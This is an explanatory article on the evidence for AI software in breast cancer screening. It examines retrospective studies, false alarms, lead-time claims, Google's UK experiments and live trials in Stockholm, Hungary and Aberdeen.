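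Risk scores also change little until close to diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *AI risk scores increase over time in women who develop breast cancer* describes a study of 54,014 women, 817 of whom had cancer. Six years before diagnosis, the median five-year risk score was 2.1 for women who later had cancer and 1.8 for the others. On the final mammogram, the medians were 6.6 and 2.2, respectively.

### Tracing "6 years in advance" to its source

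In June 2026, a claim about detection software spread from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (RSNA, 2026). In it, Fredrik Strand, a radiologist at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, said that about 20% of breast cancers show signs "already visible to AI around 6 years before diagnosis". HealthDay's *AI Systems Can Potentially Flag Breast Cancer Years Before Diagnosis* (2026) repeated the claim a week later. In the headline of *Mammography Study* (2026), a Diagnostic Imaging article, Hall asked whether AI could detect potential cancers up to a decade ahead.

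In a look-back study published in *Radiology*, Sarah Hickman, Strand and colleagues ran three commercial AI systems on 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 Swedish women. France's Institut national du cancer gives the abstract in *Artificial Intelligence Detection Scores in Screening Mammography for Early Breast Cancer Alerts*. The researchers set each system's threshold to 90% specificity, so that it flagged 10% of women without cancer. At that threshold, the systems flagged 19.0 to 19.7% of cancers six years before diagnosis and 12.7 to 17.0% ten years before.

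Random scores would have flagged 10% of the cancers at the same threshold. The software flagged twice that share six years before diagnosis, and 3 to 7 percentage points more than chance ten years before. If 1% of women will be diagnosed with cancer six years later, about 2% of the flagged women will be. A difference of that size is of little use to a doctor advising one woman, but it could help a screening programme decide whom to offer extra scans.

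The press release said the systems achieved 90% specificity "in up to 19.7% of individuals", which mixes up the healthy women with the women who had cancer. It also described the data as coming from a large screening population, although 38.5% of the women in the study had cancer. The researchers had deliberately included many more cancers than a screening programme would find, and corrected for this in the analysis. Hall does mention the enriched data, and reports that the team did not check whether high scores matched the location of the later tumour. The 20% may therefore include mammograms that the software flagged for a harmless spot, sometimes in the other breast.

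### Healthy women at the same threshold

Many look-back studies, including those by Lång and colleagues, Moshina and colleagues, and Oberije and colleagues, run the software only on women with cancer and report the share of interval cancers it flags. That share means little by itself, because software that flagged every woman would score 100%.

In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the software gave its top score to 92.7% of cancers found at screening, 40.0% of interval cancers and 9.1% of women with a negative screening. The table applies these shares to 1,000 hypothetical women, of whom 6 have screen-detected cancers and 2 have interval cancers, close to the Norwegian programme's rates.

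| Outcome | Women per 1,000 screened | Of these, given the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at screening | 6 | 5.6 |
| Interval cancer | 2 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 992 | 90 |

Radiologists already find the cancers in the first row. To benefit from the software, they would have to pick out the one woman with an interval cancer from about 113 flagged healthy women. Lång and colleagues found that a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of women, still correctly flagged 4.7% of interval cancers. At that threshold, a programme with the same cancer rates would catch about one extra interval cancer per 10,000 women screened.

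Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 120 false alarms, mammograms that two AI systems had both placed in the top 5% of risk scores but that came from women with no cancer diagnosis in the following six years. In about 70%, the software had marked only specks of calcium. None of the marks was on a spiky mass, the most common finding in a comparison group of real cancers. Radiologists called 56 of 60 examinations normal when they had the women's earlier mammograms to compare, but only 35 of another 60 when they did not. Radiologists can thus dismiss many false alarms by checking older images to see whether a finding has changed.

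Retrospective studies also assume that a flagged woman was healthy if no cancer surfaced later, and count her as a false alarm. If radiologists had passed her mammogram as normal, she had no ultrasound or biopsy at the time. Some of these women may have had a slow-growing tumour or an in-situ cancer, in which case the flag was right. The study would then overstate false alarms, but acting on those flags could also have led to overdiagnosis. Without those tests, nobody can tell how many such women there were.

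### From a flag to a diagnosis

Current software rarely marks the wrong place for cancers that radiologists find at screening. In their review of high scores, Martiniussen and colleagues found that the software had correctly marked 119 of 120 such cancers in at least one view. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, tested Lunit's software on 318 breasts with cancer. Its sensitivity was 88.7% when it only had to flag the breast and 87.5% when it also had to mark the tumour.

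Marks on older images are much less reliable. In Bergen, the marks were correct in only 16 of 27 marked examinations. A wrong mark can do harm even if the woman has cancer, because her recall examination may focus on healthy tissue, and a normal result there could reassure her and her doctors while the tumour grows elsewhere.

Even when the software marks a cancer correctly, the radiologist still has to act on the mark. Watanabe, Lim and colleagues (2019) tested whether radiologists do so in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, with funding from CureMetrix, the software's maker. Of 317 cancer patients with earlier mammograms, they kept the 90 whose old images showed something that two radiologists thought warranted recall, and used the oldest such image for each. The paper describes these mammograms as taken up to 5.8 years before the cancer's eventual work-up, but the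 average gap was 2.1 years.

Seven other radiologists then read the 90 cancers, mixed with 32 normal examinations. They recalled 51% of the cancers on their own and 62% with the software's marks. On average, each radiologist accepted about 10 correct marks on cancers they had not recalled at first and ignored about 17. Nishikawa's group had seen the same under-reliance with the older software. Three in four women in this test set had cancer, whereas in routine screening nearly all marks are false alarms, so radiologists there might well dismiss more of the correct ones.

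In the example of 1,000 women, the software flagged 0.8 of the 2 interval cancers, or 40%. If 58% of those had both a correct mark and a visible sign, as in Lång's data, and radiologists acted on 36% of them, as Watanabe's did, they would catch 0.17 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 8% of the interval cancers. This is only a rough estimate because it combines figures from three different programs and settings.

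Recall does not guarantee a diagnosis either. At the original screening, the Swiss programme recalled 16 of the 119 women with interval cancers for further tests, sometimes including a biopsy, and none of the tests found the cancer. Ten of these 16 women's mammograms later received an AI score of 50 or more. An AI flag for these ten women would have repeated a suspicion that doctors had already investigated and dropped.

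### A "lead time" of 13.3 months

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, studied 454 women at Seoul National University Hospital who had already had cancer in one breast and then developed a new cancer in the other. Lunit's software flagged 271 of the new cancers on the mammogram closest to the diagnosis. The researchers then ran it on all the women's earlier follow-up mammograms, a median of seven per woman. In 81 women, it marked the correct location on at least one earlier image. The median lead time, measured from the earliest flagged image to the biopsy that confirmed the cancer, was 13.3 months.

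The median describes only those 81 women. The other 373 (82%) had no earlier flag, so the median gain over all the cancers was zero. The figure is also not a lead time in the usual sense, because the women in Seoul had regular check-ups with mammograms and ultrasound, and doctors often found the cancer before symptoms appeared.

The result depends largely on the schedule of those check-ups. Women at the hospital had mammograms every year or every six months. If the software flagged a tumour on the annual mammogram before the final one, and the biopsy took place a few weeks after the final one, the calculated lead would be about 13 months. Flagging the same tumour one examination early would give a lead of two years in Norway and three in England, because programmes there take mammograms less often. The tumour became detectable at some point between two examinations, and rereading old mammograms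 cannot locate that point more precisely.

This problem affects interval cancers less because they are usually diagnosed after symptoms appear. The time from the flagged mammogram to diagnosis is therefore a reasonable estimate of true lead time, provided that someone would have acted on the flag. In Lång's data, 57% of interval cancers were diagnosed more than a year after screening.

Jung and colleagues also had a comparison group of 454 women without a new cancer, but they ran the software only on each woman's last mammogram. It wrongly flagged 28 of them, or 6.2%. Over seven mammograms, 36% of healthy women would get at least one false alarm if the flags fell independently, but the share would stay near 6% if the software kept flagging the same harmless spots in the same women. The true figure for the Seoul women is probably in between, and the researchers could have measured it from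 the healthy women's older mammograms.

### Which cancers show up early

Length bias affects look-back studies too, because a cancer that leaves a trace on a mammogram four years before routine screening finds it must grow slowly. In the Norwegian data of Gjesvik and colleagues, the average AI score of breasts with a later interval cancer rose from 18 to 20 to 33 over the three screenings, while the score for cancers found at screening rose to 83. The researchers concluded that interval cancers probably develop faster and that many are invisible on the earlier mammogram.

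Most of the 61 cancers that Martiniussen and colleagues traced back four years were still small when ordinary screening found them. Their median size was 11 to 15 millimetres, depending on which AI system had flagged them, and about a quarter of the invasive ones had reached the lymph nodes. Diagnosis two or four years sooner might have spared some of the women with affected lymph nodes from more serious disease. Many of the others might have had lighter treatment, or much the same treatment and more years as a cancer patient.

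The strongest evidence that earlier detection could matter comes from the women with the worst outcomes. In Lång's study, 35 of the 429 women had died of their interval cancer or had cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body. The radiologists could see no sign of cancer on the earlier mammograms of 20 of these 35 women. In eight of the 35, the software had given the top score and correctly marked a tumour that was visible in hindsight. One of the eight was a 57-year-old woman with a growing mass that two readers had passed at screening. Fourteen months later she had a 12-centimetre tumour that had already spread. Lång and colleagues think women like her would most likely have benefited from earlier detection, though nobody knows whether the eight cancers had already begun to spread when the mammograms were taken.

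## Google's system in the British screening programme

Look-back studies don't test how radiologists respond to AI flags. In March 2026, researchers from Google and several English hospitals published an experiment in which 22 working readers saw AI flags on old mammograms and were asked whom to recall. The software was a newer version of a system that Google had presented six years earlier.

### The 2020 paper and the objection to it

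McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), combined three neural networks. One scored single lesions, one each breast and one the whole examination, and the system averaged the three results. The researchers tested it on 25,856 women screened at two English centres, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, and on 3,097 women from a hospital in Chicago.

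In England the software wrongly flagged 1.2 percentage points fewer of the healthy women than the first human reader did, and it detected 2.7 points more of the cancers. The first difference was statistically significant, but the margin of error on the second ranged from 3 points worse to 8.5 points better. The gains were larger in Chicago, at 5.7 and 9.4 points, but there the software was compared with radiologists reading alone at a single hospital.

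In England the system surpassed only the first reader, although the paper's summary describes it as "capable of surpassing expert readers". It was non-inferior to the second reader and to the final decision after double reading, meaning that the researchers could rule out its being worse by more than 5 percentage points. In a separate test, the software's overall accuracy, the measure Fenton's team had used, was 0.740, well above the average of 0.625 for six American radiologists. Only two of the six had specialist training in breast imaging, and McKinney and colleagues accepted that more specialised readers might have done better.

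The researchers also simulated a change to double reading. Where the software agreed with the first reader, that decision became final. Where it disagreed, the simulation reused the original decisions of the second reader and the panel. This cut the second reader's work by 88% with about the same accuracy. But those people had never seen an AI flag, so the simulation assumed that a flag would not have changed their decisions.

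Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody outside Google could repeat the work. Google had released neither the code nor the trained networks. Google's paper also left out basic settings, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each adjustment) for two of the three networks. Without these, they wrote, the paper became a "promotion of a closed technology".

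McKinney and six Google colleagues supplied the missing settings in a reply printed with the objection, and pointed out that any researcher can apply for access to the British images. They refused to release the trained system, arguing that regulators would probably class it as a medical device, that it might leak information about the patients whose images it was trained on, and that developers need a sustainable business.

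Google's refusal to release the system mattered more to a screening programme than the settings did. A programme wants to know how the finished system performs on the women it screens, and without a released copy only Google and its chosen partners could test this. The two 2026 studies are tests of this kind. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public body, funded the project, but Google staff took part in both studies.

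### Why a sensitivity of 54% is not poor

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Christopher Kelly of Google and colleagues ran version 1.2 of the software on mammograms from 115,973 women at five English services. Most of the women had attended in 2015 or 2016. The software flagged 54.1% of those who were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Specificity was 94.3% for the software and 95.2% for the reader.

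Both sensitivities look low because 39 months of follow-up includes next-round cancers as well as interval cancers. Counting next-round cancers also lowered measured sensitivity in Quinn and colleagues' data. With short follow-up, the readers' recall decisions largely determine which cancers are counted, because a woman without symptoms is rarely diagnosed unless a reader recalls her.

Of the 2,001 cancers in the study, the programme found 876 at the original screening. Another 336 were interval cancers and 789 were next-round cancers. A reader who flagged exactly the 876 cancers found at screening would therefore have a sensitivity of 44%. The software's sensitivity was 91.3% when the researchers counted only the cancers found at screening.

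The software flagged 25.0% of interval cancers (about 84 women) and 25.1% of next-round cancers (about 198). It flagged only 5.7% of the women who stayed free of cancer, so these early flags were far more common than chance would produce. The software was less reliable at locating the cancers. Among the flagged interval cancers, 88.0% had a mark in the correct breast and 58.1% had one on the precise lesion. For next-round cancers, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%. The lesion figures rest on fewer women because the researchers knew the exact location of the cancers at only two of the five services. Multiplying the flagged share by the lesion share gives a correct mark on about 15% of all interval cancers and 13% of all next-round cancers.

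Kelly and colleagues also report that the software's cancer detection rate was 9.33 per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first reader. The software's rate includes the early flags, although nobody had acted on them.

The software flagged about 200 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more women without it. At first screenings, however, it flagged 7.1% of women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and its detection rate was, if anything, slightly higher. Unlike radiologists, the software never uses earlier images, so it isn't at a disadvantage when there are none. At later screenings it flagged more women than the human readers did.

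The researchers then calculated what would happen if the software replaced the second reader. Readers would spend 32% less time, and the number of cancers flagged would rise by 18 to 20%. The first reader and the software together would flag 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and miss 40 that the two humans had flagged. Of the 231, 93% were high-risk by the study's definition, which covers all invasive cancers and high-grade in-situ cancer. That is some reassurance about overdiagnosis, though the definition also includes slow-growing invasive tumours. The gain also depended on arbitration panels upholding the new flags. This was the larger uncertainty, because the calculation stopped at the point where a flagged woman's case went to a panel.

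### The same flags after arbitration

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, compared two versions of double reading for 45,602 women from two of the five services, both in London. One version paired the first reader's original decision with the second reader's, and the other paired it with the software's. One service normally arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every proposed recall. Under those rules, 8,732 cases needed arbitration, 3,449 from the human version and 5,283 from the AI version.

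Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers from the two services made the decisions in pairs. They had 3 to 36 years of experience, but only one had used AI before. For training they watched a ten-minute video and went through 100 cases with the answers shown. In the experiment they first viewed each woman's current mammogram and any from the previous round. Then they saw the earlier readers' notes or, in the AI version, the first reader's notes and the software's boxes around suspicious areas. The software gave no score or reason for any box.

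| Women | Number | Two readers: flagged before arbitration | Two readers: recalled after | One reader and AI: flagged before arbitration | One reader and AI: recalled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancer | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer | 44,879 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

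The figures before arbitration count a woman as flagged if either the first reader or the software flagged her. The software alone flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, and the first reader added the other cancers counted in those figures.

Most of the women flagged early were not recalled after arbitration. In the AI version, 124 women with a later cancer were flagged before arbitration, and the pairs recalled 31 of them. In the human version, 51 were flagged and the pairs recalled 21. The software's advantage shrank from 73 women to 10, or about one in every 4,500 screened, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader with the software did not lead to earlier detection.

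Arbitration would have caused some of the loss even without the software. The original panels had recalled all 352 women whose cancers the programme found at screening. When new pairs judged the same cases with the same two human opinions, they dismissed 26 of the 352. Arbitration is hard because cancers are rare even among the cases sent to it. Of the 8,732 cases, 8,148 came from women without cancer.

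The experiment met its main aim, which was to show that the AI version was not worse than two human readers by more than 5 percentage points. The result for sensitivity is convincing, because the AI version was 1.2 points better and the margin of error extended only to 0.7 points worse. A 5-point margin is very loose for specificity, since a fall of that size would more than double the number of recalls. The actual result was far from that limit, as the pairs recalled 3.9% of women in the AI version and 4.2% in the human one.

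The software also shifted work from reading to arbitration. The number of first and second readings fell by 46%, allowing for the 8.7% of women whose images the software could not handle, for example because of breast implants. Arbitrations rose by 22% at the service that already arbitrated every recall and by 142% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, readers would still save 36 to 44% of their time. In services where radiographers do much of the reading but only radiologists arbitrate, radiologists would save less.

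### The 93 overruled cancers

The pairs overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. Thirteen of these cancers were ones that the programme had found at screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Warren and colleagues compared the software's boxes with the true location of the tumour, which they knew for 84 of the women:

| Software's boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer only | 24 |
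| On the cancer and also elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not on another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

In the 36 women in the last row, the readers were right to see nothing suspicious in the box. The software's flags counted as correct only because these women had cancer elsewhere in their breasts, which a recall would have found only by chance.

That leaves 48 women with at least one correct box, or about one per 1,000 women in the study. The readers did not necessarily miss a visible sign of cancer in these women. For interval and next-round cancers, experts used later images to mark the cancer's location on the old mammogram, so a box can be in the right place when there is little or nothing to see. In the Swedish study by Lång and colleagues, two radiologists found no sign of cancer in a third of the interval cancers with the top score. Reader error is most plausible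 for the 24 women with a box on the cancer and none elsewhere.

The 20 women with additional boxes had false marks as well as a correct one. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without it. A pair of readers who saw at once that one box surrounded a harmless speck of calcium may have trusted the next box less. Twelve of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards said that the software flagged too many calcifications. Fifteen trusted it "somewhat", five trusted it more than that, and one did not trust it at all.

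Earlier images probably also contributed to the overruling, because a slow-growing tumour can look the same after three years. In the Norwegian review, such images had helped radiologists dismiss false alarms. Of the 93 overruled cancers, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI version. The readers said the images had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cancers that had them, or 71% according to another passage in the paper. That is 46 to 50 women. The pairs recalled none of them, so the images must have changed those decisions towards dismissal.

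The earlier images did not mislead readers in all of those cases, because some of the women were among the 36 with a misplaced box, where readers were right to dismiss the mark. Across all cases with earlier images in the AI version, readers said the images had changed their decision 60% of the time, nearly as often as in those cases. Comparing with earlier images led readers to miss some cancers, but it also protected many healthy women.

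The software flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the pairs overruled it on 2,307 of them. They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each cancer they dismissed, or 48 counting only the cancers the software had boxed correctly. Recalling everyone they had dismissed would have found at most one cancer for every 26 recalls. The Dutch radiologists studied by van der Waal and colleagues were at a similar point, where further flags would have found one cancer for every 34. By that standard the pairs' overall strictness was ordinary, but they had no way to pick out the few dozen correct boxes from the thousands of wrong ones.

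Warren and colleagues suggest that the software could show how confident it is in each box, state whether it has marked a mass or calcifications, and take earlier images into account. Each change would give a pair of readers something to consider besides the box. Nobody has yet tested whether these changes would have changed the decisions in the 24 clearest cases. The result may also not apply exactly to routine work, because the readers knew which opinions came from the software, had almost no experience with it, and were deciding about women whose care was long over, unlike the panels that handled AI flags in live screening in Stockholm, Hungary and Aberdeen.

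Google's public account gave more space to the cancers its software flagged than to what happened to those flags. Matias and Shetty (2026), in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, reported that the software had identified 25% of previously missed interval cancers and that panels "occasionally overruled" cancers it had detected. The 93 overruled cancers were a small share of the 5,283 arbitrations in the AI version. But the software had flagged about 105 interval and next-round cancers in this experiment, and the arbitrating pairs overruled 80 of them, roughly three in four. A week later Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, gave the figure of 93 and called it a downside of arbitration. On the day of publication, the news report *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (Coast FM, 2026) said that the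 human and AI pair had performed about as well as two humans.

### A live test in London

In the other half of their work, Kelly and colleagues tested the software in working clinics, to find out whether the connection worked and whether the software behaved as it had on the old images. Between November 2023 and February 2024 it processed new mammograms from 9,266 women at 12 sites of the same two London services. The results did not affect any woman's care.

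The connection worked, and the software's result was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after the mammogram, compared with about two days for the first human reading. The study excluded 15% of examinations, for reasons such as implants or additional images. In a real AI workflow, most such women would still need two human readers.

The threshold, which the researchers had set for each service using mammograms from 2016, led the software to flag too many women. They had agreed that the software should flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. After about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service, where the first reader flagged 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader flagged 5.3%. If the flags had counted, the panels would have had to review several times their usual number of cases.

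In the weeks after the researchers raised the threshold, the software flagged 6.7% of women at the first service and 10% at the second, while the human readers flagged 4.7% at both. This put the software just within the agreed limit at the first service, but at the second its rate was still more than 5 percentage points above the human readers' rate.

Yet the software still ranked the women well. Its overall accuracy, measured for each breast against cancers found at screening, was 0.98 in London, the same as on the old images. Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 50 and a healthy woman's mammogram scores 47 on an old X-ray machine. A new machine that sharpens the image differently might raise her score to 52, so the software flags her although nothing in her breast has changed. If the scores of women with cancer rise by the same amount, they still rank above hers, so the number of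 flags changes but the overall accuracy does not.

The retrospective data contain a likely example. Most women there had their mammograms on an older Hologic model, and the software flagged 6.3% of them, compared with 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model. Kelly and colleagues think the newer model explains part of the shift in London, but not all of it. Human readers had become stricter in the eight years between the two sets of images, and the mix of women attending changed from week to week. Warren and colleagues also cite a case in which a manufacturer's upgrade to a machine's software changed the performance of an AI system.

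### What a programme has to watch

Drift that causes too many flags is easy to notice because arbitration fills up within days. If a new machine lowered the scores instead, the software would flag fewer women, and a busy service might mistake the smaller workload for an improvement. The cancers the software missed would surface over the following three years.

This could easily happen with machines that are rare in the training data. Siemens machines supplied 0.9% of the software's training images but make up about 16% of the machines in the British programme. In Warren's experiment, the AI version was 5.7 percentage points less sensitive than two human readers on Siemens images, but that was a difference of two cancers out of 35 and may be due to chance. One of the five services in the larger study used only Siemens machines, and the software performed about as well there as elsewhere.

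Within weeks, a programme can compare the share of women the AI flags on each type of machine with the share flagged by the human first reader. This comparison revealed the problem in London. The service needs to agree limits in advance, base the threshold on recent local images, and repeat the check after every new machine or upgrade. Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can correct moderate drift but that large changes in the images may require retraining.

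Raising the threshold is also likely to remove early flags first, because they tend to have lower scores. A service that raises it to keep arbitration manageable may therefore lose some of the earlier detection for which it bought the software.

Checking whether the software still finds cancers takes much longer than counting flags. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a service needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. It needs as many again for each group of women it wants to check. At the rate of 8 cancers per 1,000 women in their own five services, 150 to 200 cancers would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. The London test produced 73 cancers in about two months. At that pace, the two services together would need four to five months to check the software for all women, and around four years for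 a group that makes up a tenth of them, such as women from one ethnic minority or women examined on one type of machine.

Kelly and colleagues want independent platforms to monitor performance in real time, because a developer should not be the only one checking its own product. At the time of the study, the British programme lacked some of the means for this. Its national computer system could not record an AI result automatically, and eight of the nine services that the researchers interviewed still used paper worksheets to read mammograms.

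Cases in which readers overrule the software's flag also need follow-up. Warren and colleagues propose telling readers what happened to the women the software flagged. In the British programme, if a cancer was found at the next screening round, readers would learn of it three years after their decision.

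## AI as one of the readers in Stockholm, Hungary and Aberdeen

In live screening in Stockholm, Hungary and Aberdeen, radiologists judged AI flags and decided whether women were called back for tests. Radiologists in all three places first read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence those readings. The experiment *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives some support for this precaution, since radiologists flagged 84% of cancers on their own and 78% with AI advice.

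### Three readings of every mammogram

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022 and covered 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each read every examination independently. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists met to decide on recall, with access to the AI's score and its outlines of suspicious areas.

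In this paired design, every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could work out afterwards what each combination of readers would have found. For one radiologist plus AI, they counted the women the first radiologist or the AI had flagged, and left out those only the second radiologist had flagged. They then looked up what the panel had decided and whether a biopsy had confirmed cancer.

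| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 |

The trial's main aim was to show that one radiologist with AI would find at most 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists. One radiologist with AI found 4% more, with a margin of error from no gain to 9%. This was 11 more cancers, or about one for every 5,000 women. For every 100,000 women screened, the hospital would need 100,000 fewer readings by radiologists but about 1,560 more consensus discussions.

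The result for AI alone looks even better, with about half the recalls and only four fewer cancers detected. The difference is four because the AI did not flag 23 cancers that the radiologists had flagged, but flagged 19 that both had passed. The AI also worked alone only in the first reading. Two radiologists still decided on recall, and they knew what their colleagues had thought of each mammogram. If a hospital used AI as its only first reader, its panel would have to review thousands of flagged women without a first reader's human opinion, and it might not dismiss as many of them as the panel in the study did.

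The panel's knowledge complicates the other comparisons too. Dembrower and colleagues think the panel leaned towards dismissing women whom only the AI had flagged, because two radiologists had already seen nothing suspicious. In a service with one radiologist and AI, only one radiologist would have cleared these women, so the trial may understate what the AI can add. The trial's double reading also differed from ordinary practice, because the panel saw AI scores for the women whom radiologists had flagged. Those scores may have led it to recall some women with cancer and dismiss others.

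In all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged, its mark was on the tumour. This partly reflects which women the panel recalled, since it would rarely recall a woman over a mark on healthy tissue. Eleven of the 19 (58%) were invasive, compared with 78% of the cancers that the radiologists had flagged. Five of the 11 were larger than 2 centimetres or had reached the lymph nodes. Nineteen cases are too few to tell whether the AI's extra cancers include a larger share of in-situ disease, which would matter for overdiagnosis.

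### Whose flags the panel followed

A follow-up, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), sorted the panel's decisions by who had flagged each woman. It included 54,991 women, slightly fewer than the original trial, so the cancers in the table add up to fewer than 269.

| Who flagged the examination | Women | Recalled by the panel | Cancers among those recalled |
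|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

Radiologists on the panel were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single colleague as one flagged only by the AI. Yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers from a third as many recalls. The panel also recalled women more often when two radiologists had flagged them than when the AI and one radiologist had, although recalled women were ten times as likely to have cancer if the AI was one of the two readers.

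Further recalls find fewer cancers, as they did for the Dutch radiologists, so the 22% doesn't prove that the panel should have recalled far more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The panel dismissed 1,800 of these women. About 45 of them would need to have had cancer for recalls in that group to find cancer as often as recalls of women flagged by both radiologists but not the AI. These data don't show whether the true number is 5 or 50.

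The evidence that the panel trusted colleagues too much is firmer. The panel made 623 recalls, nearly half of the total, when the AI had not flagged the woman, and found 18 cancers, or one for every 35 recalls. Some of these recalls were justified, since those cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the panel seems to have made very little use of the AI's low scores, which were strong evidence against cancer.

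Dembrower's team planned to follow every woman screened for 23 months, because interval cancers could show how many of the dismissed women had cancer. That period ended in May 2024 for the last women screened, but in 2025 AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* still described the interval cancer analysis as work to come. The hospital did not wait for the analysis, and one radiologist with AI support has read its screening mammograms since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023).

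Even when the analysis appears, it cannot show whether one radiologist with AI leaves fewer interval cancers than two radiologists, because the trial applied every combination of readers to each woman's mammograms and so has only one set of interval cancers. Suppose only the AI flags a woman's tumour and the panel recalls her. Doctors treat her, so nobody learns whether the tumour would have become a lump within two years or stayed hidden for ten. With two radiologists and no AI, she would not have been recalled, and her tumour might have become an interval cancer.

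### An extra look after double reading in Hungary

At the Hungarian screening provider MaMMa Klinika, radiologists kept their usual double reading and arbitration. The AI's result was used only if they decided not to recall a woman. If the AI flagged her, another radiologist reviewed the images with the AI's marks on them. Because the AI step cannot remove a recall or a cancer that the radiologists have already found, the extra recalls and cancers can be counted directly.

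Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* how the clinic introduced AI-assisted reading in three phases. Several of these researchers worked for Kheiron, which made the software.

| Phase | Women | Flagged by AI after a normal double reading | Extra recalls per 1,000 women | Extra cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
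| Pilot at one site, April to September 2021 | 3,746 | 10.6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pilot at four sites, April to December 2021 | 9,112 | 11.2% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Routine use at four sites, July 2022 to January 2023 | 15,953 | 7.4% | 3.0 | 0.7 |

The second phase includes the first, so the total is 24 extra cancers and 70 extra recalls among about 25,000 women, or roughly 1 extra cancer and 3 extra recalls per 1,000 women.

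In the first pilot, one senior radiologist reviewed 396 flagged examinations and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. When every recalled woman has cancer, the reviewer is usually recalling only the obvious cases, so some cancers may have remained among the other 390. In both pilots, the clinic had told the women that their results were normal before recalling them, which may have made reviewers reluctant to act on slight evidence. Once the AI was in routine use, fewer than one in four of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis.

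It is less clear why the extra detection halved in routine use. The clinic had moved to a stricter threshold to keep the work manageable, but that can't fully explain the drop. When Ng and colleagues recalculated the four-site pilot at an even stricter threshold, the AI still flagged 11 of the 13 extra cancers, and it flagged only 3% of women for another look instead of 11%. With only 13 extra cancers in the pilot and 11 in routine use, chance could explain much of the difference.

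Even without AI, the clinic's radiologists found 13 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, far more than the Dutch or English programmes find. Ng and colleagues suggest that women were catching up on screening after the pandemic. The clinic also screens women who come on their own initiative. The AI might find fewer extra cancers in programmes where fewer of the women screened have cancer.

Of the 18 extra cancers with a recorded type, 15 were invasive, and 8 of the 17 with a recorded size were no larger than 10 millimetres. Some of these may have been slow-growing. Ng and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 98% for routine use, but followed the women for only two to nine months. In a programme that screens every two years, most interval cancers would not yet have appeared.

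### Aberdeen and the instruction to recall subtle changes

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen used a newer version of the same software in the same role, to check mammograms that human readers had judged normal. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 of the 17,421 women the service screened between February and October 2023. Only 93 women opted out, but a coding error stopped the service from sending nearly 5,000 women's images to the AI, and the software could not process about one in ten of the remaining examinations. Recall and detection rates among the women left out by the coding error were similar to those among the other women, so the error probably did not distort the results.

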